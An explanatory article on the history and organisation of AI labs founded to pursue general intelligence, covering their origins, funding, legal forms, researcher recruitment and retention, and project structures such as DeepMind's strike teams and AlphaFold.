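# How AI labs founded to build general intelligence were organised

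## What these labs are and where they came from

An AGI lab is a research organisation whose founders named artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something close to it, as their goal before they had a product. AGI means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, unlike software for a single job such as translating text or recognising faces. DeepMind, which three founders started in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014, was the first such lab to grow large. OpenAI followed in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

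Experts have never agreed on what would count as AGI, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* points out. Some definitions are based on the ability to learn and others on performance. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) defined a general system as one that can acquire knowledge and skills in almost any field by itself. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, defined AGI as a program that does intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as outperforming people in most economically valuable work. A system that knew almost nothing but could learn any trade in a week would meet Voss's definition, but it would not meet OpenAI's until somebody had trained it. Superintelligence, the word in Safe Superintelligence's name, goes further and means a system better than people at every kind of task.

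DeepMind, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence fit the description of an AGI lab without much argument. Anthropic fits more loosely. Its charter, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies' governance, gives its purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, without mentioning general intelligence. It still belongs in the group because its founders had left OpenAI to build and study the most capable general-purpose models and had no product to sell when they began. Elon Musk's xAI also fits loosely, since Musk gave it the aim of understanding the universe. So does the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which names AGI as its aim but grew out of a hedge fund. Numenta and Vicarious, two Californian companies that modelled their work on the brain, also aimed for general intelligence. Google Brain does not fit, because it began in 2011 as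 a project to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products, according to Google DeepMind, the lab Google made in 2023 by merging Brain with DeepMind.

### What universities and companies could not offer

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind from its founding, said in a conversation at Stanford that if the company had not worked out, he would have found a way to do the same research in academia or somewhere else (McDowell, 2026). The reason for starting a company was to do the research faster and on a larger scale.

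A professor usually works with a handful of doctoral students who each need papers and a degree within a few years, so such a group cannot easily build large software. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, learned how hard such software is to build after he left academic life to start the AI company Webmind in 1997. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), he admitted that his design for a thinking machine came from theoretical work and that he had never run a big engineering project, which turned out to be a large part of the job. University groups also lacked compute, the hardware and running time needed to train and run AI systems. A company with rich owners can buy far more of it than a university department can. Hassabis expected the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014 to bring access to Google's computing power, among other benefits.

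Large companies already had engineers and compute, but a research department funded from a product budget has to show how it helps the product. As Hodson describes the plan, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to combine the drive of a start-up, the brains of the best universities and the money of a very rich company, while he kept control of the research.

This plan meant giving up some things that universities do well. An academic can choose a question and send the paper to a journal without asking an employer. Hodson found that some DeepMind researchers complained of having to fight through layers of internal approval before they could submit anything. The lab also depended heavily on work that others had made public. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 150,000 structures that laboratories around the world had worked out over some fifty years and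 put in a shared database. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that this reliance on public data was one reason for making AlphaFold's predictions free.

The low opinion of corporate research looks too harsh in hindsight. Google Brain, which was supposed to improve products, invented the transformer in 2017. Almost all of today's language models use this network design.

### Webmind, Novamente and Adaptive AI

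Companies with the same goal had existed for more than a decade before DeepMind, and the people who ran them largely gave the goal its name. Voss told Intel in an interview that he and two other people coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2002. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, but Voss, Goertzel and their circle popularised it.

Webmind was the largest of these ventures. Goertzel and five co-founders planned to build a program that could think, and then sell it. They designed the mind as a population of small software agents, spread over many machines on the internet, with each agent looking for patterns in the others. In early 1998, the family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer, put up enough money to fund the company for a few months. A column in *The Wall Street Journal* then brought in money from wealthy readers, and a friend's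 loan covered the next gap. In 1999 a small Chicago venture firm invested, along with a retired banker who became chief executive. More than once, money arrived only a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out. Goertzel (2021), in *Goertzel CV May 2021*, puts the total raised at $21 million. At its peak the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

Webmind's thinking machine made no money, so the staff built simpler products from parts of it. One program read the news to predict financial markets. It tested well but was nearly impossible to sell, because investors had heard the same pitch from too many frauds. The company sold another program, which sorted documents into categories, to a few customers. The engineers finished the first complete version of the main system at the start of 2001. It had about 750,000 lines of code and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach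 it. By then the dot-com crash had begun. Customers stopped buying, an overseas media company pulled out of an investment after eight months of negotiation, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

A week later Goertzel wrote about what had gone wrong, blaming bad luck, poor marketing and a mismatch between research and business. A business needs every action to contribute to profit, he wrote, but a researcher can rarely be sure that an experiment will. He wished he had raised five years' funding at the start, as designers of new computer chips sometimes can.

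That is a founder's view of his own failure, and it probably understates how much the design was to blame. The system had hundreds of interacting settings and ran too slowly for the experiments needed to tune them, so it might well have used up five years' money too. Goertzel's essay includes a counterexample, the Cyc project, which tried to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. It had kept its funding since 1984 and, in his opinion, had achieved little.

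Goertzel went on to run Novamente, which was founded the year Webmind collapsed. It had about 15 programmers and scientists by his count, and more than 20 people in all according to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008). It supported itself through consulting, including work on virtual dogs for online worlds, search tools for US Army intelligence and text mining for the National Institutes of Health. Money for AGI research was scarce. Of the grants and contracts Goertzel lists for 2001 to 2009, only two have AGI research as their stated purpose: $100,000 from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation in 2001, and a grant from Enhanced Education that began in 2008.

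Voss had more business experience. He had taken an earlier computer company public in 1987, when it employed 400 people, and sold it in 1992, according to *About Peter Voss*. In 2001 he formed Adaptive AI, whose team worked on a first general-purpose engine until 2008 and then used it to answer companies' telephone calls. He says in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* that the team's AGI research "was essentially halted."

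Voss argued in Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that customers want good results soon, and that the quickest and cheapest way to get them is to write human knowledge about the task into the program by hand. Each shortcut improves the product at that task without making the system more general. To separate research from commercial work, Voss set up a second company in 2014, AGI Innovations, which did only research and had $4 million and a 30-month plan.

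The early companies stayed small partly because patient investors were rare and paying customers pulled the work towards narrow software. It is also far from clear that the designs would have worked at any size.

### DeepMind in 2010

One of DeepMind's founders had seen some of this from the inside. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Goertzel at Webmind before he went back to university to write a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), at the University of Lugano. The thesis builds on a formal definition of intelligence that Legg had developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

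$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which can be anything a computer could simulate, from a game of noughts and crosses to a stock market. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and environments with shorter programs get more weight. The sum runs over all such environments, so a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else scores badly, because chess is only one term in the sum. No procedure finds the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it works better as a statement of the target than as a test. Legg asked in his last chapter whether building such machines would be a good idea.

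Hassabis was a chess prodigy who became a video game designer and ran his own game studio from 1998 to 2005. He closed it to take a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend from Hassabis's school days. Hodson dates the company's official founding to 15 November 2010. In *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) described the founders' idea as combining machine learning, in which programs improve from data, with systems neuroscience, the study of how parts of the brain work together.

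DeepMind's business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. For Hassabis, solving intelligence meant building AGI and, if possible, understanding the mind along the way. "Everything else" meant the large open questions of science and medicine. The few British venture capitalists who heard the plan were, he recalls, "quite confused". It was hard to sell because AI was then "a very unfashionable area", as Hassabis (2019) put it in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*. The company raised about £2 million at the start, most of it from the American investor Peter Thiel.

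That was a fraction of what Webmind had raised, so DeepMind started with no advantage in money, but it worked differently. The founders bet on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards, and they tried it on video games. In *Pong*, an electronic table tennis game from the 1970s, the program received only the score and the picture on the screen, which was made up of about 20,000 dots. At first it moved its bat at random. When it scored a point, the training procedure adjusted the program's neural network, a web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, to make the moves before the point more likely.

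For some months this produced nothing. Hassabis remembers the program repeatedly losing 21–0 while the money ran down, and wondering whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning games. DeepMind's engineers had a score after every game and could move the same program to a different game without redesigning it, whereas Webmind's had needed more than three years to assemble a complete system they could test.

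Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab, and Hassabis became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

### The labs that followed

OpenAI's early researchers also trained programs on games, but its later work, and nearly all of Anthropic's, has centred on large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of writing to predict text. Further training adapts it to answer questions and carry out tasks.

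Scaling such models, that is, increasing their size, data and compute, improves them with surprising regularity. A team at OpenAI found in 2020 that each tenfold increase in a model's size cut its prediction error by roughly 16 per cent, as long as data and compute did not run short. Several members of that team later founded Anthropic. If money can buy progress this predictably, a lab's founders have to decide whom to raise it from and what to promise in return, and they settle much of this when they choose a legal form.

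A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus. The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and a company can give up its PBC status. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law in April 2023 and dropped the status thirteen months later.

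| Lab | Founded | Founders | First legal form | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | British private limited company | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Nonprofit | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (wording of 2018) |
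| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Public benefit corporation | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | For-profit company; benefit corporation a month later | Understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | For-profit company | Unravel the mystery of AGI |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | For-profit company | Build safe superintelligence, and no other product before it |

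## How the labs recruited researchers

When DeepMind was hiring its first staff, hardly anyone knew how to do deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of the field, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that there were about 50 experts worldwide that January, many of them still graduate students. He thought DeepMind employed about a dozen of them and that Google had just bought the company mainly for that reason. Google reportedly paid more than $400 million, which on Bengio's figures comes to over $30 million per expert.

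### DeepMind and its academic groups

Most of these experts had trained with one of a few professors, and DeepMind's founders already knew several of these professors' groups. Hassabis and Legg knew the Gatsby Unit at University College London, which studies the mathematics of learning in brains and machines. Legg had done his thesis research at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute whose scientific director was Jürgen Schmidhuber. Three more members of Schmidhuber's group, Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul, went to DeepMind, according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars*. Volodymyr Mnih, the first author of DeepMind's paper on Atari games, had done his doctorate with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto.

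DeepMind offered the researchers it recruited much of what they liked about a university, with more engineers and no teaching. The company had no product, but they still went to conferences and published papers that Bengio considered fairly high-level.

In October 2014 DeepMind, by then part of Google, hired two whole teams from Oxford. Nando de Freitas, Phil Blunsom and two Oxford graduates had started Dark Blue Labs to make software that understands ordinary language. Andrew Zisserman and two colleagues had started Vision Factory to recognise objects in images. Robohub reported that the *Financial Times* put the cost of the two companies at $50 million, or about $7 million for each of the seven founders.

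The three professors among the recruits kept joint posts at Oxford, according to ITPro's *Google snaps up two companies in artificial intelligence push*. Google also gave the university a seven-figure sum to be shared by two departments, according to *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind*, from St Hugh's College, Oxford. Oxford's Department of Computer Science thanked the four members who were leaving fully or partly for securing "such a fantastic donation".

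DeepMind also let professors keep their university posts when it opened its first laboratory abroad, in Edmonton, in 2017. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and two colleagues continued teaching at the University of Alberta. Sutton said the university would pay them as part-time professors and DeepMind would also pay them a salary, according to BloombergQuint's *DeepMind Goes to Alberta For First International Lab*. The university welcomed the lab as a way to keep talented people in Canada. DeepMind closed the lab in early 2023.

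This way of recruiting worked as long as researchers saw DeepMind as a research institute. DeepMind's share of hiring for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, according to data from the company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Richer competitors account for some of the fall, but current and former staff also told Nolan that the lab had turned towards Google's products and away from open-ended science. One former engineer said, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab."

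### OpenAI's list

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". He wrote that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He thought they could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would earn what they might at a start-up (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

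Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe, asked Altman what the lab was for, and Altman answered, "To build safe human-level AI". Brockman writes in *My path to OpenAI* that he decided the right people will sometimes join once somebody is bold enough to state the goal. At a dinner in Menlo Park that summer, the guests discussed whether anyone could still build a lab of the world's best researchers from nothing, and judged it "not obviously impossible". Brockman volunteered to try. Bengio helped him list the best people in the field, and nine of them joined.

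OpenAI's founders planned to pay a base salary of $175,000, according to Business Insider. They also considered adding stock in Y Combinator. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk complained that this would muddy people's incentives. On 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the new team. He proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk agreed. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the recruits, called the money other companies offered him "borderline crazy" and turned it down.

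The mission clearly mattered to recruits, since they gave up a lot of money for it, but the founders did not rely on it alone. They also raised pay by 57 to 114 per cent of the planned base salary.

OpenAI also promised to publish its research, which appealed to people who had built their careers on papers. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, emailed the other founders that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who joined because of the promise could not have known that he expected it to lapse. His email is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

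OpenAI also hired staff through internships. In *Team update*, Tang, Clark and Brockman named seven former interns who had taken full-time jobs, including Paul Christiano, who later became well known for work on AI safety. Other early recruits came from Google Brain, start-ups and a trading firm, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent*.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to report its highest salaries to the American tax authorities. Its filing showed that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher, more than $800,000 for only part of that year (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, including over $7 million on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*.

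Later filings are a poorer guide to pay. Fortune (2024) reported that the filing for 2023 lists $76,001 for Altman and $322,201 for Sutskever. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm that gave staff a share in its future profits, and the filing probably leaves out most of what that share was worth.

### Buying people

In an acqui-hire, a company buys a firm mainly for its staff and may have little use for its product. This lets the buyer recruit a team whose members it could not hire individually. In 2013, Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's small company, DNNresearch, to recruit Hinton and some of his students.

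Since 2024, large companies have often licensed a start-up's technology and hired the people they wanted from it, instead of buying the company. The licence fee lets the start-up's investors recover their money. Because the start-up is not sold, competition authorities are less likely to delay the deal, though they can still investigate it. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, an AI company that Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded after leaving DeepMind and Google.

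Google made a larger deal with Character.AI in August 2024. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had quit Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built there, and then co-founded Character.AI. Google paid more than $2 billion to get him and part of his team back, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese account of the departures from Google, gives the figure as about $2.7 billion. The payment also covered a licence. Google made Shazeer a leader of Gemini, its main family of models, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later.

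Meta's spending on recruitment was the most visible. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made many of the offers himself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

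Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). But the campaign had some success. By Zeki's count, 21 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, OODA Loop reported. That position is easier to take at a company whose shares are rising fast. A year later, Amodei was worried about new staff joining for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios.

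At OpenAI, stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to *The Wall Street Journal*'s *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Employees can't easily sell shares in a private company, so OpenAI lets them sell some to outside investors in secondary sales. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares.

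### Holding people

Companies usually give employees stock in instalments, often over four years, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Google and Meta have offered researchers faster schedules that sometimes let them turn stock into cash within months, according to Fortune (2026). A faster schedule makes an offer more attractive but gives the recruit less reason to stay.

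Young labs can struggle to keep researchers because their stock may be worth nothing for years. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, lost four co-founders within about a year. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff told Fortune that the departures were more about money than anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that people expected to sell soon on the stock market. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave, said she wanted a more focused job than running a company. She returned to OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

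Contracts can also delay a move. A notice period keeps an employee on the payroll for weeks or months after resigning, and a non-compete clause then bars the person from joining a rival for a set time. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes alongside very high pay. DeepMind has held some London staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. English courts enforce these clauses if they find them reasonable, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not allow them for ordinary employees.

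An employer in California can still sue over trade secrets. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which Apple is suing. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates.

None of this stopped some of DeepMind's best-known scientists from leaving in the summer of 2026. Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June. A day later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic "after nearly nine years" (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. By August, 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind, and the lab had moved most of the original team to other projects.

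On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean had recruited Vinyals to Google 13 years earlier after a quick exchange of emails, and now he had talked him into leaving (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). In September David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, brought six "cofounders" into his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Four of them were former DeepMind colleagues (Fortune, 2026).

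### How many stay

Famous departures are weak evidence about the thousands of other employees. Two companies have tried to measure staff movement more broadly. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to find the share of new staff still at a lab two years after joining. Zeki, whose figures Nolan published, compared the number of people arriving at ten companies with the number leaving, using public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs. It excluded managers and executives.

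| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its lead in arrivals per departure is partly an effect of growth. Two labs that each start the year with 100 researchers and lose seven have the same departure rate. If one grows by 152 per cent, it must hire 159 people, or almost 23 for each departure. If the other grows by 27 per cent, it must hire 34, or about five for each departure. The first lab's ratio is therefore more than four times as high because it grew faster.

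DeepMind's decline is harder to dismiss. About 12 people joined for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with 2 in the third quarter of 2026. By SignalFire's figures for 2023 and 2024, DeepMind kept new staff almost as well as Anthropic did, so the problem seems fairly recent.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. A large lab has more people who could leave, and SignalFire accepts that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff explains some of its gap. Zeki's more recent count is consistent with this pattern. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic.

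### What universities lost

The labs' first recruits were often researchers who would otherwise have taught later recruits. By early 2014 Google had hired Hinton part-time and Facebook had hired Yann LeCun. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said the company had attracted Hinton by offering to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. He put Google's share of the top machine learning experts at somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent.

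Bengio stayed in Montreal. He told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier, and that as an academic he could choose his own problems and work towards very long-term goals. Companies had begun to fund him because they could see they would run out of people to hire, and he planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year.

Joint posts like those in Oxford and Alberta kept some teaching going, and the donations helped, but a professor with two employers has less time for students. The pay gap also kept growing. By 2018, universities and governments needed AI experts but could not match private salaries, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit*.

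Not all students have benefited from the competition to hire their teachers. According to SignalFire's report, new graduates made up only 7 per cent of hires at the 15 largest technology companies, and the number of new graduates hired had more than halved since 2019. DeepSeek is an exception, as it hires many recent graduates of Chinese universities.

### One lab or several

Hassabis had hoped that the best AI researchers would end up working together, and he sometimes imagined them finishing the work on general intelligence in a secluded research centre. He expected collaboration to make the work faster. He wrote in 2019 that breakthroughs come sooner when different disciplines meet, and he recruited game designers and ethics researchers as well as computer scientists. He also thought collaboration would be safer. A lab that is far ahead can hold back a dangerous system while its researchers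 study it, but when several labs are level, each has reason to fear that pausing will hand the lead to a less careful rival.

DeepMind's early record supports the argument about speed. With perhaps a quarter of the world's deep learning experts, it produced programs that played Atari games and then AlphaGo. But researchers at a single lab tend to favour the same approaches. Around 2019, many people at DeepMind looked down on OpenAI's large language models as brute force, and DeepMind fell behind for a while as a result. If everyone had worked for Hassabis, the field might have bet on large language models years later.

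The pool split too early for anyone to test the argument about safety. Musk had invested in DeepMind and sat in on a meeting of its safety board in 2015, and by the end of that year he had helped found OpenAI. OpenAI's own pool also split. Brockman names six people who were on the list for the Menlo Park dinner, including Altman. Four of them later started rivals to OpenAI: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Musk founded xAI.

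One recruiter told Axios that researchers move partly for money and partly from "some ego about changing the world". But Altman wanted a lab outside Google because he did not trust Google to be the first to build general intelligence, and anyone who shared that worry had a reason to join him, however well DeepMind treated its staff. Keeping researchers in a single lab requires an owner whom nearly everyone trusts, and neither Google nor OpenAI's leaders were trusted that widely. Colleagues can also leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023 after the board removed Altman.

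Leaving has also become much easier because investors are so willing to fund new labs. Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in its first funding round, whereas DeepMind's founders had about £2 million. Google has even agreed to invest in Discovery Loop, according to MediaPost's *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In* (2026). A senior scientist who disagrees with the head of a lab can now start another one and take some colleagues along.

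## How research work was organised

A lab whose researchers can easily leave has to let them choose at least some of their own work. This also benefits the lab, because nobody can predict which idea will succeed. But AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the large language models all came from many people working on one project for a long time, with far more compute than any of them could have had alone.

Exploratory research and large projects compete for the same processors. Suppose a lab has 1,000 processors and 50 researchers. If each researcher gets 20 processors, the lab can test 50 ideas at once, but nobody can train a large model. If one project takes 900, everyone else has to share the other 100. Each lab had to decide when to stop exploring and commit to a large project, and who would make that decision.

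### Strike teams at DeepMind

By 2017 DeepMind had hired about 250 scientists and divided its researchers into four main groups, according to *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (Murrell, 2017), which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times* and Business Insider. One group worked on neuroscience. Another, "frontiers", was mostly physicists and mathematicians who tested the most speculative theories. Hassabis said he wanted the scientists to let their creativity "run riot". He had said in an interview the year before that he spent at least as much time on DeepMind's organisational efficiency as on its algorithms.

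A strike team took people off their usual work for a limited time to reach one defined goal. Hassabis borrowed the idea from video-game development, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with his biographer. Game designers try many ideas at first and throw most of them away. At some point the studio has to stop experimenting, and everyone builds the same game until it is ready to sell. DeepMind's managers similarly let researchers explore, then at a chosen moment suspended the open-ended work and moved people onto a single codebase.

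Researchers usually write rough programs for their own experiments, so one person's improvement may not work with another's. With the shared code, everyone could build on each improvement that passed its tests.

Researchers at DeepMind reported on their progress every two months, and team leaders used the reports to allocate resources. The lab's *Pong* program had gone for longer than two months without winning a point, so the system depended on leaders who could judge whether a project with no results yet might still succeed.

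### AlphaFold

The AlphaFold project shows every stage of a strike team, from choosing the problem to breaking up the team. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had been trying to predict the shape from the chain since the 1970s.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis listed three things DeepMind looks for in a scientific problem: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding met all three. An average protein could take roughly $10^{300}$ shapes, the public database of known structures supplied the data, and the field ran a contest with a numerical score.

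The contest, CASP, takes place every two years. Its organisers collect structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released, and give the entrants only the amino acid chains. Assessors then compare each prediction with the real structure. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

$P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström of their true position, $P_2$ the percentage within two ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom. A prediction with 60 per cent of its amino acids within one ångström, 80 per cent within two, 95 per cent within four and all of them within eight would score about 84. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

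DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018 and won, with a typical score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins. The result startled the small academic groups that had long dominated it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist with his own method in the competition, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that he went to the meeting "feeling melancholy". But the computational biologist Jinbo Xu said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that the winning method was broadly similar to other teams' methods. A neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a conventional program then looked for a shape that fitted those distances.

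The team tried to improve this system and got stuck. It then built a new one, with a network that predicted a protein's final shape directly and took account of the physical and geometric limits on how proteins can fold. The decision to start over would have been hard to make in an academic group, where a doctoral student who helps to discard a winning method may have nothing to publish for two years. DeepMind's researchers kept their salaries whether or not the new design worked.

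John Jumper led the work. Hassabis had put him in charge of the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper had trained in physics and chemistry. He worked with Olaf Ronneberger, who had helped design a widely used network for analysing medical images, and Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, a biologist. The 2021 paper on the new system lists 19 people as equal contributors.

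At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones. Better hardware explains only part of this result. The final training run used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for a few weeks, a modest amount for the time, although the team's earlier experiments used more computing power. The steady funding and the mix of disciplines probably mattered at least as much. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are famous because they succeeded, so we can't judge from them how often strike teams fail.

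DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026. Many of its members had moved to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Moult was not surprised, because DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?"

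The AlphaFold project had a clear end partly because of the measure chosen to judge it. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. A university department that studies proteins would normally keep working on these questions. DeepMind left much of that work to others, who have reproduced and extended AlphaFold.

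The lab has also moved away from organising its science around single problems. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads that work, said the strategy of giving every project a concrete goal "has evolved", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. His researchers now also build general Gemini-based systems to assist scientists. Before Jumper left, Google moved him and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler to a group named Code Strike, which was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI programming. The name recalls the older strike teams, but the goal is less definite than working out a protein's shape, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep improving their models.

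### Fewer and larger projects at OpenAI and Anthropic

In its first two years, OpenAI let small groups follow their own interests in fields such as robotics, games and image generation. It learned to run a large project mainly through *Dota 2*, a video game played by two teams of five. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at a simplified one-against-one version. OpenAI then enlarged the team and gave it much more compute. By the middle of 2018, the program for the full five-against-five game was using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores to play the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. It beat the world champions in April 2019.

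The team mostly used a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI already had, and much of its work went into running it on a very large scale. Other researchers at the lab used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to handle objects.

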